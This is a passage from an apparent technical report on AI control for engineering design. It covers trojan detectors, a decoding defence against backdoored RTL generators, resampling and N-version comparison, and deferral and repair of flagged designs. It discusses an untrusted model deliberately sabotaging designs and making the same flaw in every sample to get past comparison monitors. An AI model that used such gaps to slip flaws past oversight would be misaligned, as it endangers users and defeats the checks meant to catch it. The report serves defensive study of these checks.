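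*TrojanLoC* may have the same weakness. Each host design has five versions, one sound and four flawed, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues do not say whether they kept these together when they set aside 20 per cent of the data for testing. If they split the versions at random, 99.8 per cent of the test versions had at least one other version of the same design in the training data. GPT-4o was not trained on this data set, so its result does not depend on the split, and its catch rate of 94 per cent may be the more informative figure.

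Circuit size can matter too. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) report in *TROJAN-GUARD* that earlier detectors based on circuit graphs perform poorly on large designs because they were trained on small ones. Their own detector handles designs as large as a RISC-V processor, and caught 92 per cent of the trojans with 99 per cent precision in tests on a data set the team built itself.

Detectors generally do much worse on flaws unlike those in their training data, though richer measurements may help. Whitten and colleagues cite a detector called SALTY, whose developers report that it caught 98 per cent of trojan gates in host families absent from its training data, with a false alarm rate just under 2 per cent. The classifiers in the table caught a far smaller share. But sound gates outnumber trojan gates by about 158 to one in Whitten and colleagues' data, and at that ratio three out of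 four of SALTY's flags would be false.

### Trojans that do not work

A detector can also score well on examples that would never work as trojans. Krieg checked 83 of the 106 circuits in Trust-Hub against four criteria: whether the circuit does what its documentation says, whether an attacker could use it to cause harm, whether it would stay hidden from the people who check the design, and whether it survives synthesis, so that it would exist in a real chip. Only three of the 83 (3.6 per cent) met all four.

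Many examples failed because the trojan works in RTL simulation but disappears or behaves differently after synthesis. Many of the netlists failed because Krieg could find no input that would ever activate the trojan. All 28 AES examples failed, in most cases partly because they add files, modules or connections that a customer would notice immediately. Dey and colleagues tested their hybrid method on these AES examples.

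Such examples can raise a detector's score by rewarding it for finding a conspicuous trojan, or lower it by penalizing it for missing a harmless one that can never activate. The problem also affects most of the gate-level results. Krieg assessed netlists from four of the five families that Xiao, Xu and colleagues used, and none passed. Eight of the ten trojan types in the Cadence contest also come from Trust-Hub.

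Krieg's standard is strict, and some of the examples it rejects are still useful for testing detectors. Ten versions of a serial-port circuit fail it because the host circuit cannot send data properly. Krieg notes that the trojans in these circuits work, stay hidden and survive synthesis. Finding them therefore counts as a successful detection, even though the host circuit is too faulty to sell.

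The three circuits that passed are far too few to measure a catch rate. Language models can supply thousands of examples, as GPT-4.1 did for *TrojanLoC*, but somebody still has to check that each trojan works and would be hard to notice. A firm would learn more about its monitor from flaws that its engineers plant in its own designs.

### A generator with poisoned training

All of these detectors examine a finished design. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent the flaw while the model is still writing the RTL. It assumes that an outsider has poisoned the model's training data so that the model writes normal code for most requests but adds a trojan whenever a request contains a particular trigger, such as an innocent-looking word.

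The defence relies on the idea that a trigger is usually in a part of the request that doesn't affect the circuit's function. A small language model reduces each request to its functional requirements. For example, a polite request for a clean and efficient 8-bit counter becomes "8-bit counter". The generator then scores every possible next word twice, once for the full request and once for the reduced one. The defence combines the two sets of scores:

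combined = reduced + e^(−βD) × (full − reduced)

D measures how far the two sets of scores differ, and β controls the strength of the defence. For an ordinary request, D is close to zero, so the generator follows the full request. If a trigger makes the scores diverge, the weight on the full request falls quickly. With the recommended β of 1.5, the weight is 5 per cent when D is 2.

A stronger trigger therefore produces a stronger correction. If D equals the trigger's effect on the scores, the remaining effect cannot exceed 1/(βe), or about 0.25. This is not a full guarantee, because D is an average over all possible words and may differ from the trigger's effect on the words that matter.

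Yang and colleagues tested three small open models against three published attacks. On the VerilogEval benchmark, the share of trigger requests that produced a trojan fell from 89 to 2.16 per cent. On ResBench, their headline figure is 1.39 per cent, but their results with the recommended β average about 2.6 per cent. These reductions are large, but the test counted only the specific trojan the researchers had trained the models to write.

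The defence did not make the code less accurate. On VerilogEval, the defended models solved 43 to 45 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 35 to 42 per cent for models with clean training. Simpler defences did worse. Having GPT-5 rephrase each request still let through 24 per cent of the attacks on VerilogEval. Discarding everything except the list of inputs and outputs could stop all the attacks, but it cut one model's success rate from 46 to 17 per cent.

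For AI control, the method's main limitation is its assumption that a particular word in the request triggers the flaw. A model that chooses to sabotage a design may do so whether or not the request contains such a word. Both sets of scores would then favour the flaw, and the defence would not correct it. Yang and colleagues call their method a first line of defence and recommend adding functional tests, formal verification and trojan detection. The method also needs the generator's scores for every possible word, which the provider of a commercial model may not offer.

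The reduced request could be useful by itself. A bracket designer needs to know the load, the material and the available space, but may not need to know the customer's name. Leaving such details out gives an untrusted model less information about where a flaw would do the most damage. But somebody has to check that the reduced request is complete. Two engineers rated 100 of the reduced requests and found 80 complete, 17 with minor problems and 3 missing important requirements.

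### What transfers to mechanical parts and circuit boards

None of these studies includes a mechanical part or a circuit board, so any conclusion about either is an inference. The most transferable lessons are about measurement. In any domain, a test needs sound and flawed designs in realistic proportions, none of them variants of the training designs.

The detectors are harder to transfer. A hardware trojan normally needs extra logic for its trigger condition and its effect, so there are extra lines or gates to find. A dangerous bracket may have no extra features, only a radius that is too small. It also needs no rare condition to fail, because ordinary use can crack it after a few years. A circuit board can have either kind of flaw. An extra component appears in the netlist, but a capacitor with too low a voltage rating looks like any other capacitor.

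The table compares five properties that make RTL convenient to check:

| Property of RTL | Mechanical parts | Circuit boards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact notion of equivalence: two circuits give the same outputs for every input | Does not transfer. Software can compare shapes, but parts of the same shape can differ in strength. | Transfers in part. Software can match two netlists exactly, but boards with the same netlist can behave differently if their layouts differ. |
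| Written specification that engineers can turn into tests | Transfers in part. Drawings and load cases state many requirements, but engineers leave others to experience. | Transfers in part. Datasheets give limits for each component, but requirements for noise and heat are often incomplete. |
| Discrete values: every signal is 0 or 1 | Does not transfer. Dimensions and loads vary continuously, so a part can be slightly wrong. | Transfers for connections, but not for voltages, currents or temperatures. |
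| Cheap simulation | Transfers for simple load cases. Fatigue, impact and contact between parts take more computation and need physical tests. | Transfers for small circuits. Fast signals, heat and interference need more detailed models. |
| No wear or manufacturing variation in the RTL itself, although the finished chip has both | Does not transfer. Both can decide whether a part fits and how long it lasts. | Does not transfer. Component values vary, and solder joints and capacitors age. |

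## Resampling: comparing several designs for the same specification

The monitors described so far examine one design at a time and require some information about what a flaw looks like. Resampling requires less engineering knowledge because it compares several designs for the same specification. A trusted model that has no information about metal fatigue can still detect that four brackets have a 5 mm radius in the inner corner and the fifth has a 1 mm radius.

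### What two samples can show

Suppose each sample has a 10 per cent chance of containing a particular flaw, independently of the others. Exactly one of two samples then has the flaw 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Both have it 1 per cent of the time, and neither has it the other 81 per cent. If the firm plans to build the first sample and uses the second only for comparison, the two will differ in 90 per cent of cases where the first is flawed, and in 10 per cent of cases where it is sound, which are false alarms. A difference does not show which sample has the flaw, so an expert or trusted software still has to decide.

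Now suppose the model produces the flaw in every sample for one specification in ten, and never for the other nine. A single design is still flawed 10 per cent of the time, but two samples for the same specification never differ in whether they contain the flaw, so the catch rate is zero. A failure shared by several supposedly independent designs is called a common-mode failure. The value of resampling depends mostly on how common such failures are.

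Users with three samples can also take a majority vote. If each sample independently has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the vote fails 2.8 per cent of the time, when at least two samples are flawed. A rule that flags every disagreement fails only when all three are flawed, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time. However, it raises more false alarms, since three samples disagree about 27 per cent of the time. Most of the research concerns voting, because it began with systems that have to keep running. A firm that can stop and audit a design should do somewhat better than the voting results suggest.

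### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew relied on backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Like a monitor in AI control, these systems only had to detect the disagreement.

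The best-known test of the idea appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

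Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the published rates would be expected to produce about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second failed on. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

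Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of inaccuracies. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

People can work entirely separately and still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, express this with a quantity θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

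P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

For resampling, x can stand for a specification and θ(x) for the chance that a sample is flawed. If θ(x) is 2 per cent for half of the specifications and 18 per cent for the other half, the average is 10 per cent, but two samples for the same specification are both flawed 1.64 per cent of the time, not the 1 per cent expected if flaws were independent. In the extreme case, the model always fails on one specification in ten and never on the others. The variance of θ(x) is then 0.09, which raises the chance that both samples are flawed to 10 per cent.

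Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter when failures are rare. In a worked example by Eckhardt and Lee, an average version fails on about 0.02 per cent of inputs, and no more than a tenth of versions fail on any one input. Their figures imply that two versions fail together roughly 145 times as often as they would if failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

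Extra votes can also make errors more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers get an input wrong, a majority vote of three gets it wrong 65 per cent of the time, and larger groups do worse.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates critical products need. A firm that relies on resampling therefore has to measure how often its samples share flaws at ordinary failure rates, and allow for dependence at the lower rates it cannot test.

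### The same experiment with coding agents

AI agents have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

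Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether a circle of a given radius can contain three points. Many versions calculated the circle through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. Programs written in different languages by agents from different companies had this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

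Ron and colleagues found that voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, the mean number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single version. Voting also raised the share with no failures from 56 per cent of single versions to 68 per cent of groups. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

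The fall in the mean overstates the benefit of voting, because much of it comes from outvoting one very poor version. That version failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version mean. Without it, the mean is 173. The published totals fit almost exactly if 18 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, voting among the remaining 47 versions would reduce the mean only from 173 to about 136, because voting does little about a mistake that many versions share.

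Flagging disagreements would have worked better than voting. In the same reconstruction, 31 per cent of the groups contain at least two of the 18 versions, so the vote fails on those inputs. Only 5 per cent contain three, and these groups would agree on the wrong answer and raise no flag.

A better designer would have helped most, since none of the 11 admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input. But in AI control, the best designer is usually the model that the users do not trust.

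### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

A single specification might be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem five times for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and combined the rest by majority vote.

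On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88 per cent of the time, and a group of five did so 91 per cent of the time. Independent failures would have allowed roughly 95 per cent, so voting realised a little under half of the possible gain. The exact shares depend on how the programs in a group are related:

| Programs in the group | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
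|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The last row corresponds to resampling one untrusted model. The first three rows suggest that rewording the request adds little and using a different model matters much more. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which solved 98 per cent of its problems, counting only programs that survived the filter.

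Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem permits. On an index where zero means independent failures, the average pair scored 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on extreme ones. This is a bad sign for physical design, where dangerous flaws often appear only at the highest load or temperature.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. Shared mistakes limit what a vote can do, but they are less of a problem for a rule that flags disagreements, because two programs with the same mistake may still give different outputs.

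The exact shares are a poor guide to current agents designing large products, because contest problems are short and have one correct answer, and none of the twelve models is among the largest now available. The gap between one model and several is more likely to hold for those agents, since Nogueira and colleagues found it in all twelve models.

### NoTB: four families and a proof

Comparing designs by their outputs requires test inputs, and weak tests can miss a difference. For chips, equivalence checking avoids this problem because it covers every possible input. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which AI-written RTL designs deserve confidence before a trusted test or reference circuit exists.

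The method uses one model from each of four separately trained families, which in the test were Qwen 3 Coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model writes five designs for the same specification, for a total of up to 20. A commercial formal tool then compares pairs of designs. For each pair, it proves the designs equivalent, finds a difference or gives no answer.

Software puts designs in the same cluster only if a chain of equivalence proofs connects them. If A is proven equivalent to B, and B to C, all three belong together, but an inconclusive comparison doesn't link two designs. The software then counts how many model families produced the designs in the largest cluster. If the count reaches the users' chosen threshold, they accept the design. Otherwise, it goes through the normal checks.

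Alvanaki and colleagues tried this on 78 tasks, of which 70 could be evaluated, and used the benchmark's official tests only to find out afterwards which designs were correct. If every rejected task counts as a flag, their results also give a catch rate and a false alarm rate:

| Families required | Tasks accepted | Of these, correct | Share of tasks accepted | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
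| Four | 19 | 18 (95%) | 27% | 96% | 59% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 (87%) | 33% | 88% | 55% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 (85%) | 49% | 81% | 34% |

Agreement among four families is a strong signal, since the design was correct in 18 of those 19 cases, compared with 63 per cent of the largest clusters overall. But 19 cases is a small sample, and the true share could plausibly lie between 75 and 99 per cent. The share of correct designs also rises less steadily with the number of agreeing families than it appears to in the table. The design was correct in only two of the four cases where exactly three families agreed, and in nine of the eleven where exactly two did.

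The false alarm rate is the main obstacle for a firm. At 59 per cent, a firm with 200 mostly sound designs and the capacity to audit ten would get about 118 flags. The models date from 2025 and were each right slightly less than 60 per cent of the time, so stronger models would presumably agree on a correct design more often. For now, the method is better for identifying designs that need less attention than for choosing which ones to audit.

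Using fewer samples would save some work, but with only one design from each family, the share of tasks accepted falls from 27 to 14 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the first three samples. Generating all the designs for the 78 tasks cost about $15, and comparing 20 designs for one task typically took 16 minutes.

The same study shows how the alternatives perform. Four language models judged individual designs from the specification and the code:

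| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 99% | 94% |

The last two judges catch nearly all the incorrect designs because they reject almost every design, like some of the models that compared drawings with pictures. The results also depend on which model wrote the design. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 48 per cent of the incorrect designs from GPT-OSS but only 10.5 per cent of those from Qwen. A catch rate measured on one model's designs may therefore not apply to another's.

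Simulation with AI-written tests was unreliable in a different way, because the results depended on which model wrote the tests. Alvanaki and colleagues kept the designs the same and changed only that model. When four families agreed under tests by Claude, the designs were correct 43 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under tests by Gemini or GPT-OSS. In one task, Claude's tests did not include the inputs on which four faulty designs differed from 16 correct ones, so all 20 appeared to agree.

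Even a proof compares only behaviour at the circuit's inputs and outputs. If one sound design produces its output one clock cycle later than another, the tool reports a difference. This is a nuisance in RTL, but in mechanical design sound solutions normally differ.

### When sound designs have different shapes

*Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection* (Haag, Kaçan et al., 2026) applies resampling directly to shapes. A model writes several CAD scripts from one description, software builds the solids, and the method selects the one closest to all the others. It measures closeness by the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from points scattered over each surface to the nearest point on the other.

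The selected part was closer to the correct shape than a randomly chosen sample, by 8 to 10 per cent for two weaker models and 1 to 3 per cent for two stronger ones. It also beat the part an AI judge chose from the same samples. The improvement appeared with three samples and grew little after about nine.

For a monitor, the measure has two serious gaps. The software first scales the solids to a common size, so a bracket at half the specified size would match the others perfectly. The average also hides small features. A second measure, the Euler characteristic, is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces on the surface mesh. Each hole through a solid lowers it by two, so a plate missing a bolt hole stands out, but a hole of the wrong diameter does not change it.

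The test descriptions also specified one particular shape, whereas an engineering specification usually states what a part must do. In 2013, General Electric and the website GrabCAD invited engineers to design the lightest bracket that could lift a jet engine. Every entry had to have the same four bolt holes and attachment point, fit the same space and carry the same four loads. For *SimJEB*, Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021) cleaned and simulated 381 of the entries, which range from solid blocks to arches and thin beams.

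Shape was a poor guide to quality. Whalen and colleagues sorted the brackets into six types, and each type included at least one of the best compromises between low mass and low deflection, meaning a bracket that no other beat on both. A monitor that flagged designs for being shaped differently from the rest would therefore have flagged some of the best ones.

### Comparing what the designs do

A better comparison uses derived quantities, the figures that trusted software calculates from each design, such as mass, stiffness and safety factor. Haag and colleagues suggest dimensions and simulation results as criteria for future work. These quantities need different rules, as three versions of the steel bracket discussed earlier show. Each has an arm 100 mm long with a load of 500 N at its end:

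| | Flat arm, 20 × 8 mm | Same arm on edge | Flat arm, 20 × 6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the arm | 126 g | 126 g | 94 g |
| Deflection at the end | 0.93 mm | 0.15 mm | 2.2 mm |
| Bending stress | 234 MPa | 94 MPa | 417 MPa |
| Safety factor against yielding | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.85 |

The first two brackets are sound but differ in stiffness by a factor of more than six. The third is too weak but differs from the first by a factor of only 2.4, so any limit on the difference in stiffness that flagged the third bracket would also flag the second. Comparing masses works better here, but it would not reveal a weaker alloy of the same density.

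Interfaces are the easiest features to compare. The specification sets the bolt holes, connectors and allowed space, so every sample should match it to within the stated tolerance. If two samples differ by more than the tolerance allows, at least one has departed from the specification. The total forces and moments at the supports should also match across samples. Whatever its shape, a bracket that carries 500 N at 100 mm from the wall must transmit a force of 500 N and a moment of 50 N·m to the wall. An analysis with other totals has used the wrong load or supports.

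Safety factors should be compared with the requirement before they are compared with each other. If the specification requires a factor of at least 1.5, the flat and on-edge brackets both pass, and the difference between 1.5 and 3.8 matters only because it may mean wasted material.

Comparing samples is most useful for quantities without a fixed requirement, such as mass and stiffness, because a rule check has nothing to test them against. Users should first group similar designs, for example flat arms with flat arms, and then flag any sample that lies far from its group. They also need to compare enough quantities. The two versions of the notch filter circuit remove the mains hum in much the same way, but one draws ten times as much current, which a comparison of filtering alone would miss.

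The firm can use past designs to set the thresholds. It takes specifications for which experts have approved several different solutions, measures how much each quantity varies among those solutions, and sets each threshold so that only a small share of sound designs exceed it. If four thresholds each flag 5 per cent of sound designs independently, together they flag about 19 per cent. To keep the overall rate at 5 per cent, each threshold should flag only about 1.3 per cent. Estimating a rate that low takes several hundred past designs, so most firms would have to start with rough limits and adjust them.

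### A second firm checks the bridge

Civil engineers have long used a form of redundancy that avoids the problem of different shapes. For major bridges and other complex structures, a client or authority may require a second firm to check the existing design rather than produce another. The second firm builds its own model of the structure from the drawings and requirements, without relying on the designer's calculations, and works out the forces and margins. The two firms then compare results and explain any important differences.

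Two analyses of the same structure should give similar results, so the thresholds can be much tighter than for two separate designs. A firm could apply this to AI by resampling the analysis instead of the design. The untrusted model produces one bracket, and a trusted model or engineer sets up a new analysis from the drawing and the human-written load cases. If the untrusted model reported 234 MPa and the new analysis gives 310 MPa, someone has to find out why. Some difference is normal, and a tight threshold makes sense only if both analyses meet the same mesh requirements.

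Independent checking also has common-mode failures. Both firms usually follow the same design code and may use the same software, so both analyses can miss an effect that the design code leaves out. Shared physical causes can also defeat redundant hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

### If the flaw is deliberate

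Every experiment in this section measured accidental errors. None included a designer that intended its flaw to survive the comparison, so they don't measure how often comparing designs catches sabotage. They can only show how often samples share flaws by accident.

If an untrusted model sabotaged 1 per cent of its samples at random, a second sample would be sound 99 per cent of the time, and comparing the two would expose nearly every flaw. But if the model made the same choice each time it received a given specification, further samples would expose nothing. Users have no good reason to assume that sabotage would be random, because all the samples come from the same model.

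Two easy precautions make coordination across samples harder, although they cannot make the samples independent. Each sample should come from a new session without access to the others' files or messages, and the users should choose which sample to build after the comparison, preferably at random from those that pass.

A sample from a trusted model gives stronger protection. If an untrusted model's circuit is proven equivalent to a trusted model's circuit, any flaw in it must also be in the trusted circuit, where it could only be an accident. Users of *NoTB* would therefore gain more from adding one trusted model family to the cluster than from adding another untrusted one.

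Comparing a design with samples from a trusted model works only if that model can produce the design itself. The models in *NoTB* were right about 58 per cent of the time on average. A single sample from a model with that accuracy would disagree with at least 42 per cent of sound designs. Users could take five samples and accept a design that matches any of them. This would reduce false alarms, but would make users more likely to accept a flawed design because a sample has the same accidental flaw. In mechanical design, even two sound brackets rarely match, so the trusted model is more useful for repeating the analysis.

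## Deferring to a trusted designer and repairing flagged designs

After a design is flagged, the firm still needs something to build. It can replace the design with one from a trusted source (deferral) or have the trusted model repair it (trusted editing). In software, the trusted model usually writes the replacement, but in engineering it often can't, and the replacement then has to come from somewhere else. The best of the older models tested on EngDesign passed about a third of its attempts, and none of them could design an analog chip.

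### Five substitutes and their prices

Take the steel bracket from the earlier examples, with its load of 500 N at 100 mm from the wall and a required safety factor of at least 1.5. The untrusted model proposes an arm standing on edge, 8 mm wide and 13 mm tall, which weighs 82 g. The monitor flags it. The firm could use one of these instead:

| Substitute | Arm | Mass | Extra mass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
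| Catalogue part in the next size up, rated for 750 N | 20 × 10 mm | 157 g | 92% | An hour to choose, days to arrive |
| Earlier design that passed its tests at 700 N | 20 × 9.5 mm | 149 g | 83% | A few hours to confirm that it suits |
| Parametric template for flat arms | 20 × 8 mm | 126 g | 54% | Minutes |
| Hand calculation with a safety factor of 3 | 20 × 12 mm | 188 g | 131% | An hour or two |
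| Human team | 8 × 13 mm or similar | About 82 g | None | Days |

The masses come from the usual formula for bending stress, and the times are rough assumptions. A parametric template is a CAD model that engineers have approved once and that calculates its own dimensions from the load. It is quick to use, but it can't place the arm on edge unless someone built in that option. The hand calculation replaces detailed analysis with a large safety margin, which requires more steel.

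A person or trusted software has to choose the substitute. If the untrusted model picks the catalogue part or enters the load into the template, the firm is relying on the model's judgement again. An earlier design's approval also covers only the loads, temperatures and mountings used in its tests.

For larger products, the penalty for deferring can be modest. The AI-designed wind turbine foundation needs 8.1 per cent less steel than the human-designed reference, so deferring to the reference would use about 9 per cent more steel. Substitutes tend to be worst where the strong model is most useful. The TurboQuant accelerator has no reference design to fall back on, because its developers know of no earlier hardware for the method. The firm would have to commission a human team or run the method as software on an ordinary processor.

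### When deferral uses up the benefit

Let v be the advantage of an untrusted design over its substitute, c the cost of producing and monitoring it, and d the share of designs that the firm defers. The average gain per design is:

(1 − d)v − c

Using the AI saves no time on average when d, the share of designs deferred to a human team, reaches 1 − c/v, where c is the time the AI design and its checks take and v is the time the human team takes. Suppose c is one day and v is ten. The human team starts only after the AI design has failed, so a design takes 1 + 10d days on average, and the firm saves no time once it defers 90 per cent of its designs.

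The human team will usually run out of time long before that. If it can redo 20 of the firm's 200 designs a month, it can keep up only if the monitor flags no more than 10 per cent of them. A monitor that raised false alarms as often as GPT-5.6 Luna did with drawings and pictures would send the team about 60 designs a month.

The formula also assumes that deferred designs are typical. As the jet-engine brackets showed, an unusual design can be one of the best. If the most inventive 10 per cent of designs provide half of the total benefit, a firm that defers only those designs loses half of what it hoped to gain.

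Deferral also causes a problem in products with many parts, because somebody has to make each substitute fit with the parts around it. If the firm defers 10 per cent of parts at random, 88 per cent of products with 20 parts will contain at least one substitute.

### Deciding unit by unit

These costs are easier to control if a firm decides in advance where it will use AI and what it will do when it refuses the result. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, sets out a procedure for this. It divides an engineering job into units of work, such as writing the CAD program or making the mesh, and puts each unit through a series of questions. The first one that settles the matter determines the arrangement. Tan applied it to the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, with these results:

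| Question, in order | Arrangement | Units in the wing-spar job |
|---|---|---|
| Does an established tool already do this, with nothing worthwhile for AI to add? | Keep the tool | 6 |
| Is AI unable or not permitted to contribute? | No AI | 0 |
| Must a person produce the result? | AI gives labelled advice only | 6 |
| Is there an approved, checkable version of the requirement and a reliable program to check it? | Admit AI work that passes the program | 1 |
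| Is there an acceptance test with a measured error rate on many similar cases? | Admit AI work that passes the test | 0 |
| None of these | A named person accepts or rejects the AI's draft | 4 |

Only the CAD program went through an automatic gate. Tan treats the AI as an untrusted generator for such units, as in AI control. The gate ran the program, loaded the resulting STEP file in a fresh process and made 23 checks of its geometry and validity. Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the program, could not see the gate's code or the engineer's reference version. The gate covered only specified geometry, so a person separately judged whether the part suited the analysis.

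The AI's first program passed the gate, so this case did not test the fallback. If the gate had refused the program, it would have gone back to the AI, for at most three attempts in total. After that, an engineer would have written one, which would have had to pass the same gate. If that also failed, the work would have stopped and the halt would have been recorded. For an untrusted designer, three attempts may be too many, since each one is another chance to get a flawed design past the gate. A refusal that looks suspicious should go straight to the engineer.

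In the wing-spar job, the software withheld a pass and referred the question to a person although the result looked good, because the evidence was incomplete. The calculated stress in one part of the spar was 246.5 MPa, little more than half of the 469 MPa at which the metal yields. But it had risen by 25.9 per cent on a finer mesh, and the rules allowed 5 per cent.

Tan could not use the measured acceptance test because it requires many designs and Tan had only one spar to analyse. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of accepted designs are flawed, a firm has to examine 299 accepted designs and find no flaws. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent raises the number to 2,995. The firm has to repeat the test whenever the AI model changes substantially. The results also hold only if later designs resemble the sample, and the firm cannot assume they will if the model might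 sabotage its designs.

Tan also works out when a gate with a fallback beats the process it replaces. In simplified form:

gain = share admitted × (old process's error rate − AI's error rate)

Both error rates cover only the designs the gate admits. Suppose it admits 80 per cent, and 1 per cent of those fail to meet the real requirement. If the human team would have got 3 per cent of the same designs wrong, the share of good designs rises by 1.6 percentage points. If the gate instead admits mainly easy designs, and the team would have got only 0.5 per cent of them wrong, the share falls by 0.4 points.

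The formula assumes that the fallback handles refused designs as well as the old process would have. That may not hold if the team is overloaded, or if an engineer has already seen the AI's version and copies its mistake. The formula also counts every error equally, although a deliberate flaw may do more damage than an accidental one.

### Thickening an arm by one millimetre

Unlike deferral, editing removes only the flaws that the trusted model finds. If a design has two flaws and the trusted model has an independent 60 per cent chance of repairing each, it removes both only 36 per cent of the time. Deferral removes both by replacing the whole design, though the replacement may have faults of its own.

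Even a correct repair has side effects. Take an aluminium cantilever, an arm held at one end, which is 100 mm long, 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick and carries 100 N at its free end. The peak stress is:

σ = 6FL / (bt²) = (6 × 100 × 100) / (20 × 5²) = 120 MPa

If the limit is 85 MPa, the obvious repair is to make the arm 6 mm thick, which brings the stress down to 83 MPa. Suppose the underside has to stay where it is, so the extra millimetre goes on top, towards a circuit board:

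| Property | 5 mm thick | 6 mm thick | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak stress | 120 MPa | 83 MPa | Strength |
| Mass | 27 g | 32 g | Weight and balance of the product |
| Gap to the circuit board | 2.5 mm | 1.5 mm | Interference and tolerances |
| Sag at the free end | 2.3 mm | 1.3 mm | Alignment of whatever the arm holds |
| Natural frequency of the bare arm | 410 Hz | 490 Hz | Vibration |
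| Thread gripped by a 12 mm screw through the arm | 7 mm | 6 mm | Bolted joint |

The change adds 20 per cent to the arm's mass and may break two requirements that the original met. If the board needs a gap of 2 mm, the new arm is too close. If a nearby fan vibrates at 480 Hz, the new arm may shake badly even though the old one did not.

The trusted model could instead keep the thickness and widen the arm to 29 mm. The stress is again 83 MPa and the gap stays at 2.5 mm, but the arm becomes 45 per cent heavier and needs more room at the sides. *Using digital twins for managing change in complex projects* (2024) traces the general idea to Eastman and colleagues, who in 1997 described "patching", which means changing a design as locally as possible while keeping the whole consistent. The smallest change to a part can affect the surrounding parts more than a larger change would.

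### How changes spread through a product

Engineers call these knock-on effects change propagation. To keep track of them they often use a design structure matrix, a square table that lists the parts of a product in the same order along the top and down the side. An entry means that a change in the part above can force a change in the part at the left. Here is an invented matrix for the arm, with the likelihood of each effect:

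| Forces a change in | Change starts in arm | Change starts in screws | Change starts in wall plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Screws | 0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| Wall plate | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |

A change to the arm can spread to the wall plate directly, with a likelihood of 0.3, or through the screws, with a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the two routes are independent, the likelihood that the change reaches the plate by at least one of them is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact, which could be, for example, the share of the plate's design work that engineers would have to redo.

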